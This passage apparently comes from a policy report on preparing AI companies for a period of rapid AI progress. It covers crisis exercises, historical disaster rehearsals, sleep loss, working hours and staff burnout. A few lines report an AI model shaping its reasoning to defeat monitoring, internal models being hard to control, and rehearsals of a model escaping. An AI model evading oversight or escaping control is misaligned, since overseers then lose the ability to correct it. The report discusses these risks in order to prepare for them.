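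These results come mostly from tasks that people can repeat and researchers can score. An AI company can get the same benefit by debriefing staff on how they pass on alerts or cut off a model's network access. It can't expect a 25% improvement in its chief executive's judgment about whether to trust a superhuman researcher, because nobody knows how to score that judgment. The debrief is the part organisers are most likely to cut short when an exercise runs late, so they should reserve at least the last 30 minutes of a two-hour session for it.

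### Whether they improve real outcomes

Doctors can check whether training improves outcomes for real patients. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, maternity staff began training together for emergencies in 2000. The number of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth then fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000, and brain injuries linked to a lack of oxygen fell from 27 to 14 per 10,000. The study compared the years before and after training began, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the improvement.

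Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Annemarie Fransen and colleagues assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to either a day of simulation training for their teams or no training, and reported in 2017 that the training made no difference to the overall rate of complications. But in the trained units, fewer babies were injured when a shoulder got stuck during birth, an emergency in which staff must perform particular manoeuvres quickly. A later trial of the Bristol programme in 12 Scottish units found no overall reduction in babies born in poor condition.

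These studies suggest that simulation can help with a specific task, but that general benefits are hard to reproduce. The trial of operating-room checklists measured what staff did in simulated emergencies, not patient outcomes.

Researchers can rarely make a fair comparison between disaster responses with and without rehearsal. Boston's hospitals had practised for mass casualties for years before the 2013 Marathon bombing, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. But the bombs also went off near medical tents, in a city with several major trauma centres, around the time that hospitals were changing shifts, so nobody can say how many lives the drills saved.

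No comparable evidence exists yet for AI. OpenAI could provide some by publishing whether it rehearsed a model's escape before July 2026 and, if so, which parts of the real response went better than in the exercise.

### Katrina and COVID-19

Three government exercises closely resembled the disasters that followed them. In July 2004 about 300 officials in Louisiana planned for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. In 2016 more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, the UK's three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, in which a new flu virus from China killed 586,000 Americans.

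| Exercise | Problem that participants found | Time until the real disaster | What officials had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | Many residents had no way to leave New Orleans | 13 months | Postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money; left the plan unfinished |
| Exercise Cygnus | The UK couldn't cope with a severe pandemic, and care homes lacked capacity | About 3 years | Completed 8 of 22 recommendations by June 2020 |
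| Crimson Contagion | Federal agencies didn't know who was in charge; masks and ventilators would run short | About 5 months | Drafted a report in October 2019 |

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, thousands of people waited in the Superdome stadium for about three days before buses began evacuating them in large numbers. Still, rescuers and medical staff used parts of the unfinished plan from Hurricane Pam, a 2004 exercise that simulated a major hurricane hitting the city. In the UK, officials drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic after Exercise Cygnus in 2016, and it became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But preparations for leaving the EU without a deal took staff away from much of the other pandemic work.

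Crimson Contagion's organisers had the strongest excuse for its limited effect, since five months was little time to build up stocks of ventilators. Five months should have been enough to decide who was in charge, but in March 2020 the government was still moving the lead from the health department to the emergency management agency.

Historians remember these exercises because disasters followed. If an exercise leads officials to fix a problem and nothing goes wrong, few people hear about it. The three cases therefore can't show how often exercises fail, but they do show that finding a problem is not enough. An exercise improves a response only if participants find the right problem, somebody fixes it in time and the real event resembles the scenario closely enough for the fix to matter:

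chance of a benefit = chance of finding the problem × chance of fixing it × chance that the fix applies

Suppose these chances are 80%, 36% (the share of Cygnus recommendations completed) and 50%. The exercise then has about a 14% chance of helping with that problem. Finding every problem would raise this to 18%, while fixing twice as many of those found would raise it to 29%. An organisation with a long list of unfixed problems should therefore spend its next free week fixing them rather than running another exercise.

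The UK completed eight Cygnus recommendations in 44 months, or one every five and a half months. At that pace, an AI company would complete one or two in an eight-month crunch period.

### Designing a useful exercise

The people who would make the real decision need to take part in the exercise. A stand-in for the chief executive can find gaps in the plan, such as a missing phone number, but the chief executive won't get the practice. RAND's two-hour format is short enough for busy people, and the company can also invite the deputies and a board member who would have to support the decision.

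Exercises should also include surprises. Organisers might make the chief executive unreachable after 20 minutes or let the first report turn out to be wrong. Some drills should come without notice, because a duty officer who knows the start time will be ready at her laptop.

But a drill can cause harm if someone mistakes it for a real emergency. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency heard a drill message that included the words "this is not a drill", believed it and warned the whole state of a missile attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. AI companies should mark every practice message as an exercise, especially if it goes to a government or a competitor. A government that wrongly believes another country's AI has escaped might respond in a way that is much harder to reverse.

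Each exercise should include at least one timed task. For example, staff could start a harmless training job on a few chips, trigger an alert and measure how long it takes to stop the job. Suppose the alert reaches the duty officer after 4 minutes, she finds the right colleague after 25 and the job stops after 41. The longest delay was in finding the colleague, so an up-to-date phone list might save 20 minutes, compared with seconds for a faster stop command. The company can repeat the test next month to see whether the time has fallen.

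Finally, every problem needs an owner, a date and a new test. The entries below are illustrative.

| Problem | Owner | Fix due | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy's phone number was out of date | Manager of the duty roster | Same day | An unannounced call that week |
| The duty officer lacked permission to stop the job | Head of infrastructure | 3 days | Another timed stop |
| Nobody knew which official to notify | Chief lawyer | 7 days | A practice notice marked as an exercise |

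The board should see which fixes are overdue. Completing three fixes is more useful than issuing a report with 22 recommendations, and a short list makes it harder for the person responsible for a fix to claim that other items came first.

### False confidence

A successful exercise can make people less safe if it convinces them they are ready for something they have barely tested. In 2002 the US military spent about $250 million on a war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired general who commanded the enemy side, sank 16 American ships at the start with a surprise missile attack. That defeat was probably the game's most valuable result, but the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and the American side then won.

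AI exercises have a related problem, because a person has to play the AI. The AI can be only as cunning or persuasive as that player and the facilitator make it. A safety team that outwits a colleague pretending to be a superintelligence has learned very little about its chances against a real one. Facilitators can partly correct for this by telling the team that some of its safeguards have failed, without explaining how, and asking what it would do next.

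Organisers may also rehearse the wrong disaster. Lawson points out that RAND's 1996 exercise imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the US and its neighbours. Thirty years later the US was at war with Iran, and he judges cyberattacks the least effective Iranian response so far. British officials planned mostly for flu, and their plans gave little attention to stopping a virus by mass testing and contact tracing. The UK had also held a small coronavirus exercise, Exercise Alice, in 2016, but officials did much less with it. A company can reduce this risk by changing the scenario each time and keeping the timed tasks the same, since staff will probably need to stop a model or reach a deputy in almost any crisis.

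The largest gap in the published AI exercises may be that most of them begin with an obvious event, such as a pandemic or an attack that kills 26 people. The crunch period could instead begin with some measure of progress rising slightly faster than it did the month before. The acceleration at Anthropic came without a dramatic event to signal that it was time to decide.

An exercise for that situation could give players reports on a company's progress for six consecutive months, one every ten minutes, and ask after each whether they would declare that the crunch period had begun. Half the groups would get data from a real acceleration, and the other half from a single jump that soon levels off. Organisers could then count how many months the groups seeing the real acceleration took to declare it, and how many of the other groups raised a false alarm. They could run the exercise with the officials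 and executives who would make the real declaration, using the same charts they already receive.

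## Protecting the judgment and health of key people

The crunch period could last for months, whereas a tabletop exercise ends after two hours. A few people, such as the duty officers, the head of security and the chief executive, would face one serious decision after another. Lack of sleep, long hours and fear would lead them to make worse decisions, often without their noticing. Shifts, deputies and enforced rest can limit the harm, but hospital trials suggest that a badly staffed shift system may add to it.

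### Two weeks of six-hour nights

In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported an experiment with 48 healthy adults. For two weeks, three randomly chosen groups spent eight, six or four hours a night in bed, while a fourth group went three nights without any sleep. The six-hour and four-hour groups got steadily worse at mental tests, until they did as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed, so most didn't realise how impaired they were.

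Lapses in attention grew roughly in line with the time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day, added up over the whole experiment:

excess waking hours = days × (24 − hours of sleep − 15.8)

Someone who sleeps six hours a night builds up about 7 excess hours awake in three days and about 31 in two weeks. Short nights that do little harm in a three-day emergency can therefore do a lot of harm in a longer one. The experiment behind these figures lasted only two weeks, so the formula may not hold for six months.

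One long sleep makes up for less lost sleep than it seems to. In another laboratory experiment, people repeatedly stayed awake for almost 33 hours and then had 10 hours in bed. After each long sleep, they did well on an attention test for several hours. But the more sleep debt they built up, the faster their performance fell while they were awake, especially at night. An executive who catches up on sleep on Sunday might be sharp in a Monday morning meeting but unreliable by midnight.

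Deciding whether to release a model is very different from taking an attention test. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne studied a more similar task in 1999, when they kept ten people awake for 36 hours and had them play a marketing game with changing conditions. The players could still reason about a written text, but they stuck to plans that had stopped working. The sample was very small, but if the result is right, a tired crisis team may argue fluently for a decision that new evidence no longer supports.

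Some people cope with sleep loss much better than others. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) found that these differences are stable, like a trait. A chief executive who does well on five hours of sleep may expect the same of her staff, some of whom may be impaired even if they feel fine.

### Long weeks and output

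The best-known figures on working hours come from British munitions factories in the First World War. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed 122 weekly records from four groups of workers. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56.

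Working on Sunday cut output by about 10% compared with fitting the same hours into six days. Pencavel estimated that workers produced slightly more in a six-day week of 48 hours than in a seven-day week of 70. He later proposed, in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), that a long week also harms the following week's work because people start the next one tired.

Making shell parts is very different from alignment research, and nobody has comparable records for researchers. The munitions figures may understate the harm, because they leave out workers who were too ill to come in. Counting parts also misses a kind of harm that matters in research, since a tired researcher can do a full day's work and reach the wrong conclusion.

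Some AI staff already work far beyond these limits. A former OpenAI employee who left in 2025 told the BBC that they worked at least 70 hours a week there, according to 凤凰网's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026). TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. A 90-hour week spread over seven days leaves about 11 hours a day for sleep, meals, travel and family.

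These hours are also less useful than they used to be, because AI agents now do much of the work and people check it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic's staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. When human attention is the bottleneck, an exhausted reviewer who approves a bad change can waste far more than the hour she gained by staying late.

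### Shorter shifts and heavier loads

Hospitals have tested whether shorter shifts reduce mistakes. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned junior doctors in two intensive care units to one of two schedules. Those on the traditional schedule regularly worked 24 hours or more at a stretch, while those on the other worked at most about 16 hours in a row and nearly 20 fewer hours a week.

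The doctors made 36% more serious errors on the long shifts than on the short ones (136 per 1,000 patient-days versus 100). On the long shifts they made more than five times as many serious errors in diagnosis, the part of their job most like interpreting an ambiguous alert. Colleagues caught many of the errors, and the study was too small to show whether the short shifts reduced harm to patients.

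A larger trial of similar schedules in six children's intensive care units found the opposite (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). Doctors on the shorter shifts made about 53% more serious errors, even though they slept almost four hours more a week.

The most likely explanation is staffing. In 2004 the hospital added a fourth doctor to each team of three, gave doctors a template for handing over patients and scheduled an hour's overlap between outgoing and incoming doctors. In the 2020 trial, the average number of patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8 on the shorter shifts. Errors increased at the three hospitals where doctors had started with the most patients and fell at the one where they had started with the fewest. One hospital already had 10 patients per doctor. Charles Czeisler, who worked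 on both trials, says in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* that adding another 25% brings a unit to breaking point.

That explanation isn't certain. When the researchers adjusted for workload, the estimated effect of shorter shifts ranged from 46% fewer errors to 32% more, depending on how they adjusted. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025), which covers 108 studies, found that shorter shifts improved doctors' well-being, but the randomised trials showed no significant effect on deaths.

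An AI company that replaces 24-hour duty with 12-hour shifts should count how many alerts and agents each person has to watch. If it can't add people, it can run fewer risky jobs at once.

### Distress among AI staff

Evidence about AI safety staff is more limited. In July 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking, told 80,000 Hours about a survey of people working on AI risk, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question.

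| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Have trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Have had some burnout | 59% |
| Feel anxiety or worry about their work | 54% |
| Say these problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness | 52% |
| Have considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, and the survey covered more than AI. The figures also aren't unusual for a competitive profession. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of thousands of postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Burnout among technology workers in general rose by 11 percentage points in a year, according to Lenny's Newsletter (2026).

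Reports from inside AI organisations are more worrying but harder to assess. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* story that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute have taken leave because of mental distress. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that people still there were frightened, according to *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026). Neither report shows how common such distress is, but losing even three or four testers in the same month could delay the institute's work.

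Long hours may not be the main cause of burnout. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a first-hand account from the summer of 2026, describes a newcomer who burned out quickly in the San Francisco area. Colleagues there talked about AI over lunch, at home and at parties. A senior manager suggested to the writer that people find it hard to stop when they believe their work might prevent a catastrophe. AI tools can also isolate people. Fiona Fung, an engineering leader at Anthropic, has said that the company's coding assistant made employees' work lonely (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*).

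Programmes against burnout help somewhat. In 2016, Colin West and colleagues pooled studies of such programmes for doctors and found that the share with burnout fell from 54% to 44%. Both changes to working conditions and individual help, such as stress-management training, seemed to work, so a company that offers meditation classes could also shorten its 90-hour weeks.

### Why one counselling session isn't enough

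After a frightening incident, managers may want to bring in a counsellor the next day and have everyone describe what happened and how they felt. Psychologists call this *psychological debriefing*. It differs from the team debriefs after exercises, which are about how to do the task better.

Trials give no good reason to require psychological debriefing after a traumatic event. In 2002 Suzanna Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 trials and found that a single session didn't prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. Debriefing may also do harm. In a 1997 trial with burn patients, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues found that 26% of the debriefed patients had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients had been more badly burned, which may explain some of the gap.

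Most of these trials involved individual victims of accidents or violence, while an AI company would deal with a team. Amy Adler and colleagues tested group sessions with about 950 American peacekeepers in Kosovo and found no clear benefit, although few of the soldiers had been through anything very traumatic.

A manager can still help on the first day by sending people home to sleep, telling them what is known, arranging lifts or childcare, and letting anyone talk who wants to. A clinician can check on everyone about a month later and offer treatment to those who still have nightmares or can't concentrate. British clinical guidelines advise against psychological debriefing and recommend trauma-focused therapy for people with lasting symptoms.

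### A rhythm for six months

In the illustrative plan below, a sprint is an exception with an end date. Similarly, American wildfire crews normally work for up to 14 days and then take at least two off.

| Time | Work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5 | Sprint: two teams alternate on 12-hour shifts | At least eight hours in bed between shifts |
| Days 6–9 | One team handles urgent matters only | Each team takes two full days off in turn |
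| Weeks 3–26 | About 45–50 hours a week | At least one full day off every week |
| Once in weeks 7–12 and once in weeks 16–21 | A deputy runs the post for a week | The usual holder is away and out of contact |
| Later emergencies | Another sprint of up to five days, at most once a month | Two days off immediately afterwards |

Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, which is more than managers tend to expect. Three nine-hour shifts a day, with an hour's overlap at each change, add up to 189 hours a week. That takes 4.2 people working 45 hours each, plus some allowance for illness and leave. If only two people can judge a serious alert, the company should run its riskiest jobs only while one of them is on duty.

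**Deputies.** A key person's week of leave also tests whether their deputy can do the job. If the deputy has to phone them every day, the company has found a gap in its training or notes while it can still fix it. This works only if the company has already recruited and vetted deputies.

In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals taught doctors a standard way to hand over patients, although other changes over the same period may have contributed. An AI company's handover note could fit on one page, starting with the most urgent problem, then listing what has changed, who owns each open task and what would justify a different plan. The incoming officer would repeat the main points aloud. For a paused training run, the note should also include who may restart it and on what evidence.

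**Sleep before irreversible decisions.** Nobody should delete a model's weights or hand control of research to an AI after four hours' sleep. A rule could require the decision-maker to have had eight hours in bed the night before and to have been awake for less than 16 hours. If the decision can't wait, a tired decision-maker should hand it to a rested deputy. The rule shouldn't apply to stopping a dangerous run, which the duty officer should do however tired she is.

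**Standing someone down.** Staff are more willing to admit exhaustion if a break doesn't end their careers. On 23 May 1967, two weeks before the Six-Day War, Israel's military chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, collapsed from exhaustion and stress. A doctor sedated him, and he returned to work within about two days, then led the army through the war.

People may also need someone else to make them stop working, since Van Dongen's volunteers couldn't judge their own impairment. A company could let the deputy and a doctor together take a decision-maker off duty for 24 hours. A manager might abuse this power to remove a safety officer who is blocking a release, so any pause the officer has ordered should stay in force while he is away, and he should return automatically unless a doctor objects.

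Families cope better with a schedule that has an end date than with a promise that things will calm down soon. The company can pay for childcare and meals, and tell partners how to reach someone in an emergency. According to the first-hand account of burnout, relatives and old friends can also notice when a person has changed and question assumptions that everyone at work shares.

Many therapists treat anxiety by asking a client to weigh the evidence for a fear. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. A company can find suitable clinicians in advance and decide what staff may tell them about confidential work. It should also promise that managers won't see therapy records, or the people who most need help may not seek it.

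### Whether a company can afford rest

Taking two weeks off in a 26-week crisis uses up about 8% of the available time, and a competitor may not rest at all. This argument against rest is strongest in the first few days after an escape or a theft, when one engineer may know the affected system better than anyone else. The committee that studied the munitions workers also accepted that Sunday work could raise output, but only for short and isolated periods.

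If an expert quits or breaks down halfway through a 26-week period, the company loses 13 weeks of work. Two weeks of leave save as much work as they use up if they lower the chance of this by about 15 percentage points, even if rest does not improve the quality of the remaining work. Nobody has measured how much leave lowers that chance, so it is unclear whether it meets this threshold. The leave takes up about 8% of the period, but the share of work lost is smaller if people would otherwise be working hours that add almost nothing.

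If progress keeps accelerating, as in the earlier scenario with *r* = 1.5, a team that works 80-hour weeks from the start will be most tired when decisions come fastest. Each person should take leave early, because two weeks off near the end could span a doubling of software.

AI agents can make it easier for people to rest, because they keep working overnight. But if they work on anything dangerous while the only competent reviewer is asleep, she will wake to a day's worth of unchecked changes. The company can give the agents routine tasks overnight, such as rerunning old tests, and hold their changes to training code until morning.

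Tyre advises people to find out by trial, before the stakes are high, how much rest they need. This advice takes little effort to follow. A safety team could work 45 hours a week for one month and 60 the next, then compare how many planted errors its members miss in code review. One team's results would be noisy, but they would be more relevant than records from a shell factory in 1916.

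## What preparation can realistically achieve

A rested team with good plans can still fail to change anything. The crunch period might be too short for anyone to act, the emergency might be one that nobody planned for, or the people in charge might ignore the plan. A rough estimate of what preparation is worth multiplies the chances of getting past these obstacles by the benefit if everything works:

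benefit = chance of a usable window × chance that events resemble the plan × chance that leaders use it × harm it then averts

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a usable window, a 50% chance that events then resemble what the plan assumed, and a 40% chance that leaders then use the plan. If using it lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 20%, the expected reduction from preparing is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2 percentage points. If using it lowers the chance only to 27%, the expected reduction is about 0.4 points.

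All these numbers are guesses. A pessimist who chose 30%, 30%, 20% and 5 points would get a benefit of 0.09 points, while an optimist who chose 80%, 70%, 70% and 20 points would get 7.8. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing ways to improve a plan than for deciding what the plan is worth.

| Change to the original case | New benefit |
|---|---|
| Chance of a usable window rises from 60% to 70% | 1.40 points |
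| Chance that events resemble the plan rises from 50% to 60% | 1.44 points |
| Chance that leaders use it rises from 40% to 50% | 1.50 points |
| Harm averted rises from 10 to 20 points | 2.40 points |

Adding ten percentage points to the smallest number increases the benefit most, but making a plan twice as effective might take a research breakthrough. The chance that leaders use the plan is probably the easiest to raise. Within a few weeks, a chief executive can approve a plan, name someone to run it and rehearse it. If that raised the chance from 40% to 60%, the benefit would grow from 1.2 to 1.8 points.

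Making a plan more effective can make leaders less likely to use it. For example, a plan for a six-month halt might avert twice as much harm as one for a short pause, but if leaders are half as likely to use it, the expected benefit is the same.

### The unused pandemic playbook

In 2016, US National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook for dangerous outbreaks. It set out which questions officials should ask, who could answer them and which decisions would follow. KFF Health News' *Evidence Shows Obama Team Left A Pandemic ‘Game Plan’ For Trump Administration* notes that it listed new coronaviruses among the threats. The 2020 pandemic was unusually close to what the playbook had planned for, but the government didn't follow it. According to Axios' *Road not taken* (March 2020), officials following the playbook would have started gathering masks and gloves at least two months earlier.

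The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'* reports that officials in the new administration were briefed on the playbook in 2017, and that the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, was enthusiastic about it. The next year John Bolton, the national security adviser, ousted Bossert and disbanded the directorate that kept the playbook. It is unclear whether these changes explain why officials didn't follow the playbook.

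KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020) reports that administration officials called advice from 2016 dated. The White House press secretary later called the playbook insufficient and said the administration had produced its own preparedness report in 2018. Some of the advice may well have been out of date, but hospitals still needed masks. Nobody can say how many lives an earlier start would have saved, because following the playbook wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone had masks to sell.

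The Treasury's 2008 memo was more likely to be used than the playbook, because Paulson had asked for it and was still in office when Lehman failed. The administration that wrote the playbook had been gone for three years by the time it was needed. Plans at AI companies can lose their sponsors even faster, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did in less than a year. A company could require each new head of safety to read the emergency plan in the first week and either sign it or rewrite it.

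### Did better-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security Index allows a broader test. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019, just before the pandemic. The US came first, with 83.5 points.

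The ranking predicted early results poorly. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that by July 2020 countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more reported deaths per million people. After they adjusted for other differences between countries, the score was no longer a significant predictor. The share of people aged 65 or over was a better predictor, with each extra percentage point associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

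Later studies found that these early comparisons were misleading. Better-prepared countries had recorded more of their deaths, which made them look worse. After correcting for missing deaths and for age, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that each extra 10% on the Index went with about 10% fewer deaths in the first 300 days, although the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 20%. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in major EU countries and the UK, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but with lower death rates by July 2021 (−0.55).

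Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, made a much larger comparison, of 183 countries. They estimated each country's excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) and divided them by the deaths it would have had if every age group had died of COVID at American rates. After they adjusted for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. For a country that would have had 10,000 deaths at American rates, that is 2,100 fewer deaths. But the association disappeared when they used excess death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had helped create the Index.

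Even if the link is real, it may not show that preparation saved lives. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 59 countries, higher scores went with lower mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The paper concludes that a high score may mostly reflect a country's broader capacity, such as its wealth and institutions. But splitting the countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the study doesn't rule one out.

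The separate parts of the Index are more informative than the total. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between government effectiveness and the mortality ratio, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning. The correlation for exercising those plans was −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. The US ranked first on the Index but had the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries.

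These correlations suggest that a scorecard for AI companies should measure what staff can do, such as how many minutes they take to stop a training job, though they can't show that plans and exercises are useless. A company could rank first on a scorecard that counts documents and still handle an emergency badly.

### Situations nobody foresees

Some people doubt that any plan made now could fit a situation as strange as the crunch period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the ideas and inventions of the century after 1925 arriving in ten years, and accepts that even someone who tried hard in 1925 couldn't have foreseen many of the resulting problems. A planner who remembered the First World War might have stockpiled gas masks and never thought of an atomic bomb. AI plans can become outdated in a similar way. Hobbhahn's plan relied partly on reading models' reasoning, and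 less than two years later GPT-6 Astra could shape its reasoning when told to in most tests.

The paper recommends improving decision-making in general, because this helps even with problems nobody has imagined. In August 1939, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had Albert Einstein sign a letter to President Roosevelt. An economist who knew Roosevelt delivered it about ten weeks later. Nobody in 1925 could have written a good policy on atomic weapons, but the government could have given scientists a quick way to report a frightening discovery. If progress were ten times as fast, about two years' worth would happen during a ten-week delay.

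The objection is therefore strong against detailed scripts but much weaker against contacts, legal authority and practice. For example, a script for one kind of model escape might have a 10% chance of fitting the real event, while a rule about who may stop a training run might have an 80% chance.

### Stopping instead of preparing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think last-minute work on aligning superintelligence will fail. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what happens inside them, and so can't reliably choose the systems' goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so researchers wouldn't get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

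*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that using AI to do the research wouldn't save the plan. In a passage quoted in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the book says an AI able to solve the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". A weaker AI, on this view, would be safer but wouldn't find the solution.

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues that AI will probably speed up capabilities research first, because it is easier to check whether an AI has made a model more capable than whether it has made one safer. It adds that alignment may need a few brilliant ideas more than a large amount of ordinary work. One commenter thinks the biggest problem is the skilled labour needed to tell good research from research that only looks good, and guesses that AI would speed up alignment research at most threefold. For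 example, if checking takes a third of all the work and only people can do it, research can't go more than three times as fast, however many AI agents a company runs.

AI has since had some brilliant ideas, including those behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and nobody has an equivalent way to check that a superintelligence is safe. Recent progress therefore weakens the argument about brilliance more than the argument about checking. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also worries that companies won't have enough time for this research or give it enough compute, money and staff. He considers these problems extremely serious and has no clever solution to them.

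Optimists reply that nobody has to align a superintelligence in one step. Researchers could supervise an AI slightly better than themselves while it helps them align the next one, and stop if their checks fail. This works only if each system follows instructions reliably. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says it isn't obvious how hard that reliability will be to achieve, while a commenter on the post thinks it is obviously extremely hard. No experiment has settled this, but the reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest internal models are difficult to control are evidence for the pessimists.

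Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should still prepare, but for a halt. That requires a treaty text, inspectors and a list of data centres, and their institute has already drafted the treaty. If there is a 30% chance that they are right, alignment preparation that would otherwise be worth 1.2 points is worth about 0.8. Preparing for a halt is useful even if they are wrong, because solving alignment may still take more time.

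The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worries that calling only for a halt will lead people to decide that a ban lasting decades is impossible and give up, or to neglect easier ways to reduce the risk. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as fairly agnostic about whether that book's message does more good than harm.

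### If no crunch comes

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world over decades. Researchers may improve AI quickly, but organisations need much longer to redesign their work around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If this view is right, there may never be a few months in which people have to make all the main decisions. Some measures designed for such a period, like restricting powerful AI to a few companies, could also do harm by concentrating power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand many kinds of accident and misuse.

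People who expect slow change have some historical support. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that they often point to the past 100 to 150 years, when the most advanced economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived without a visible jump in that rate. People who expect fast change look further back, to growth of perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and see that growth has accelerated. Each side also has an explanation for why the other keeps getting it wrong, so new arguments rarely change anyone's mind.

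Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity. A stronger reply is that a crunch requires rapid progress only inside a few AI companies, not rapid change across the whole economy. METR has now measured such progress at one of these companies. A developer might use a model to build a dangerous successor within a month, even if a hospital takes ten years to adopt that model.

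Narayanan and Kapoor are right that resilience helps whether or not a crunch comes. Suppose a budget spent on resilience would lower the risk by 0.5 points in either case. To do better on average, the same budget spent on crunch preparation would have to lower the risk by more than 0.83 points when a crunch comes, if the chance of one is 60%. At a 90% chance, it would have to lower the risk by more than 0.56 points. Work such as fixing security flaws in a power grid belongs in both budgets.

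### Competition

A company may abandon even an excellent plan when a rival is about to overtake it. As the race became closer, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* predicts that, although Anthropic or OpenAI might be careful, many other companies will go ahead as fast as they can.

Uncertainty about whether companies will follow a plan is most damaging to plans that need all of them to take part. If each of four leading companies has an independent 40% chance of following a plan, the chance that all four do is less than 3%, while the chance that at least one does is 87%. In reality the decisions aren't independent, because the companies watch one another. If one company pauses, it may be easier for others to do the same, but a single refusal may also end talks about pausing.

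Companies do sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both during a close race. But a company is more likely to keep a promise that delays it by days than one that would lose it the lead. On its own, it can adopt measures that cause little delay, such as faster stop commands and better tests, while measures that would delay it by months probably need a law that binds its competitors too.

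### When a plan becomes an excuse

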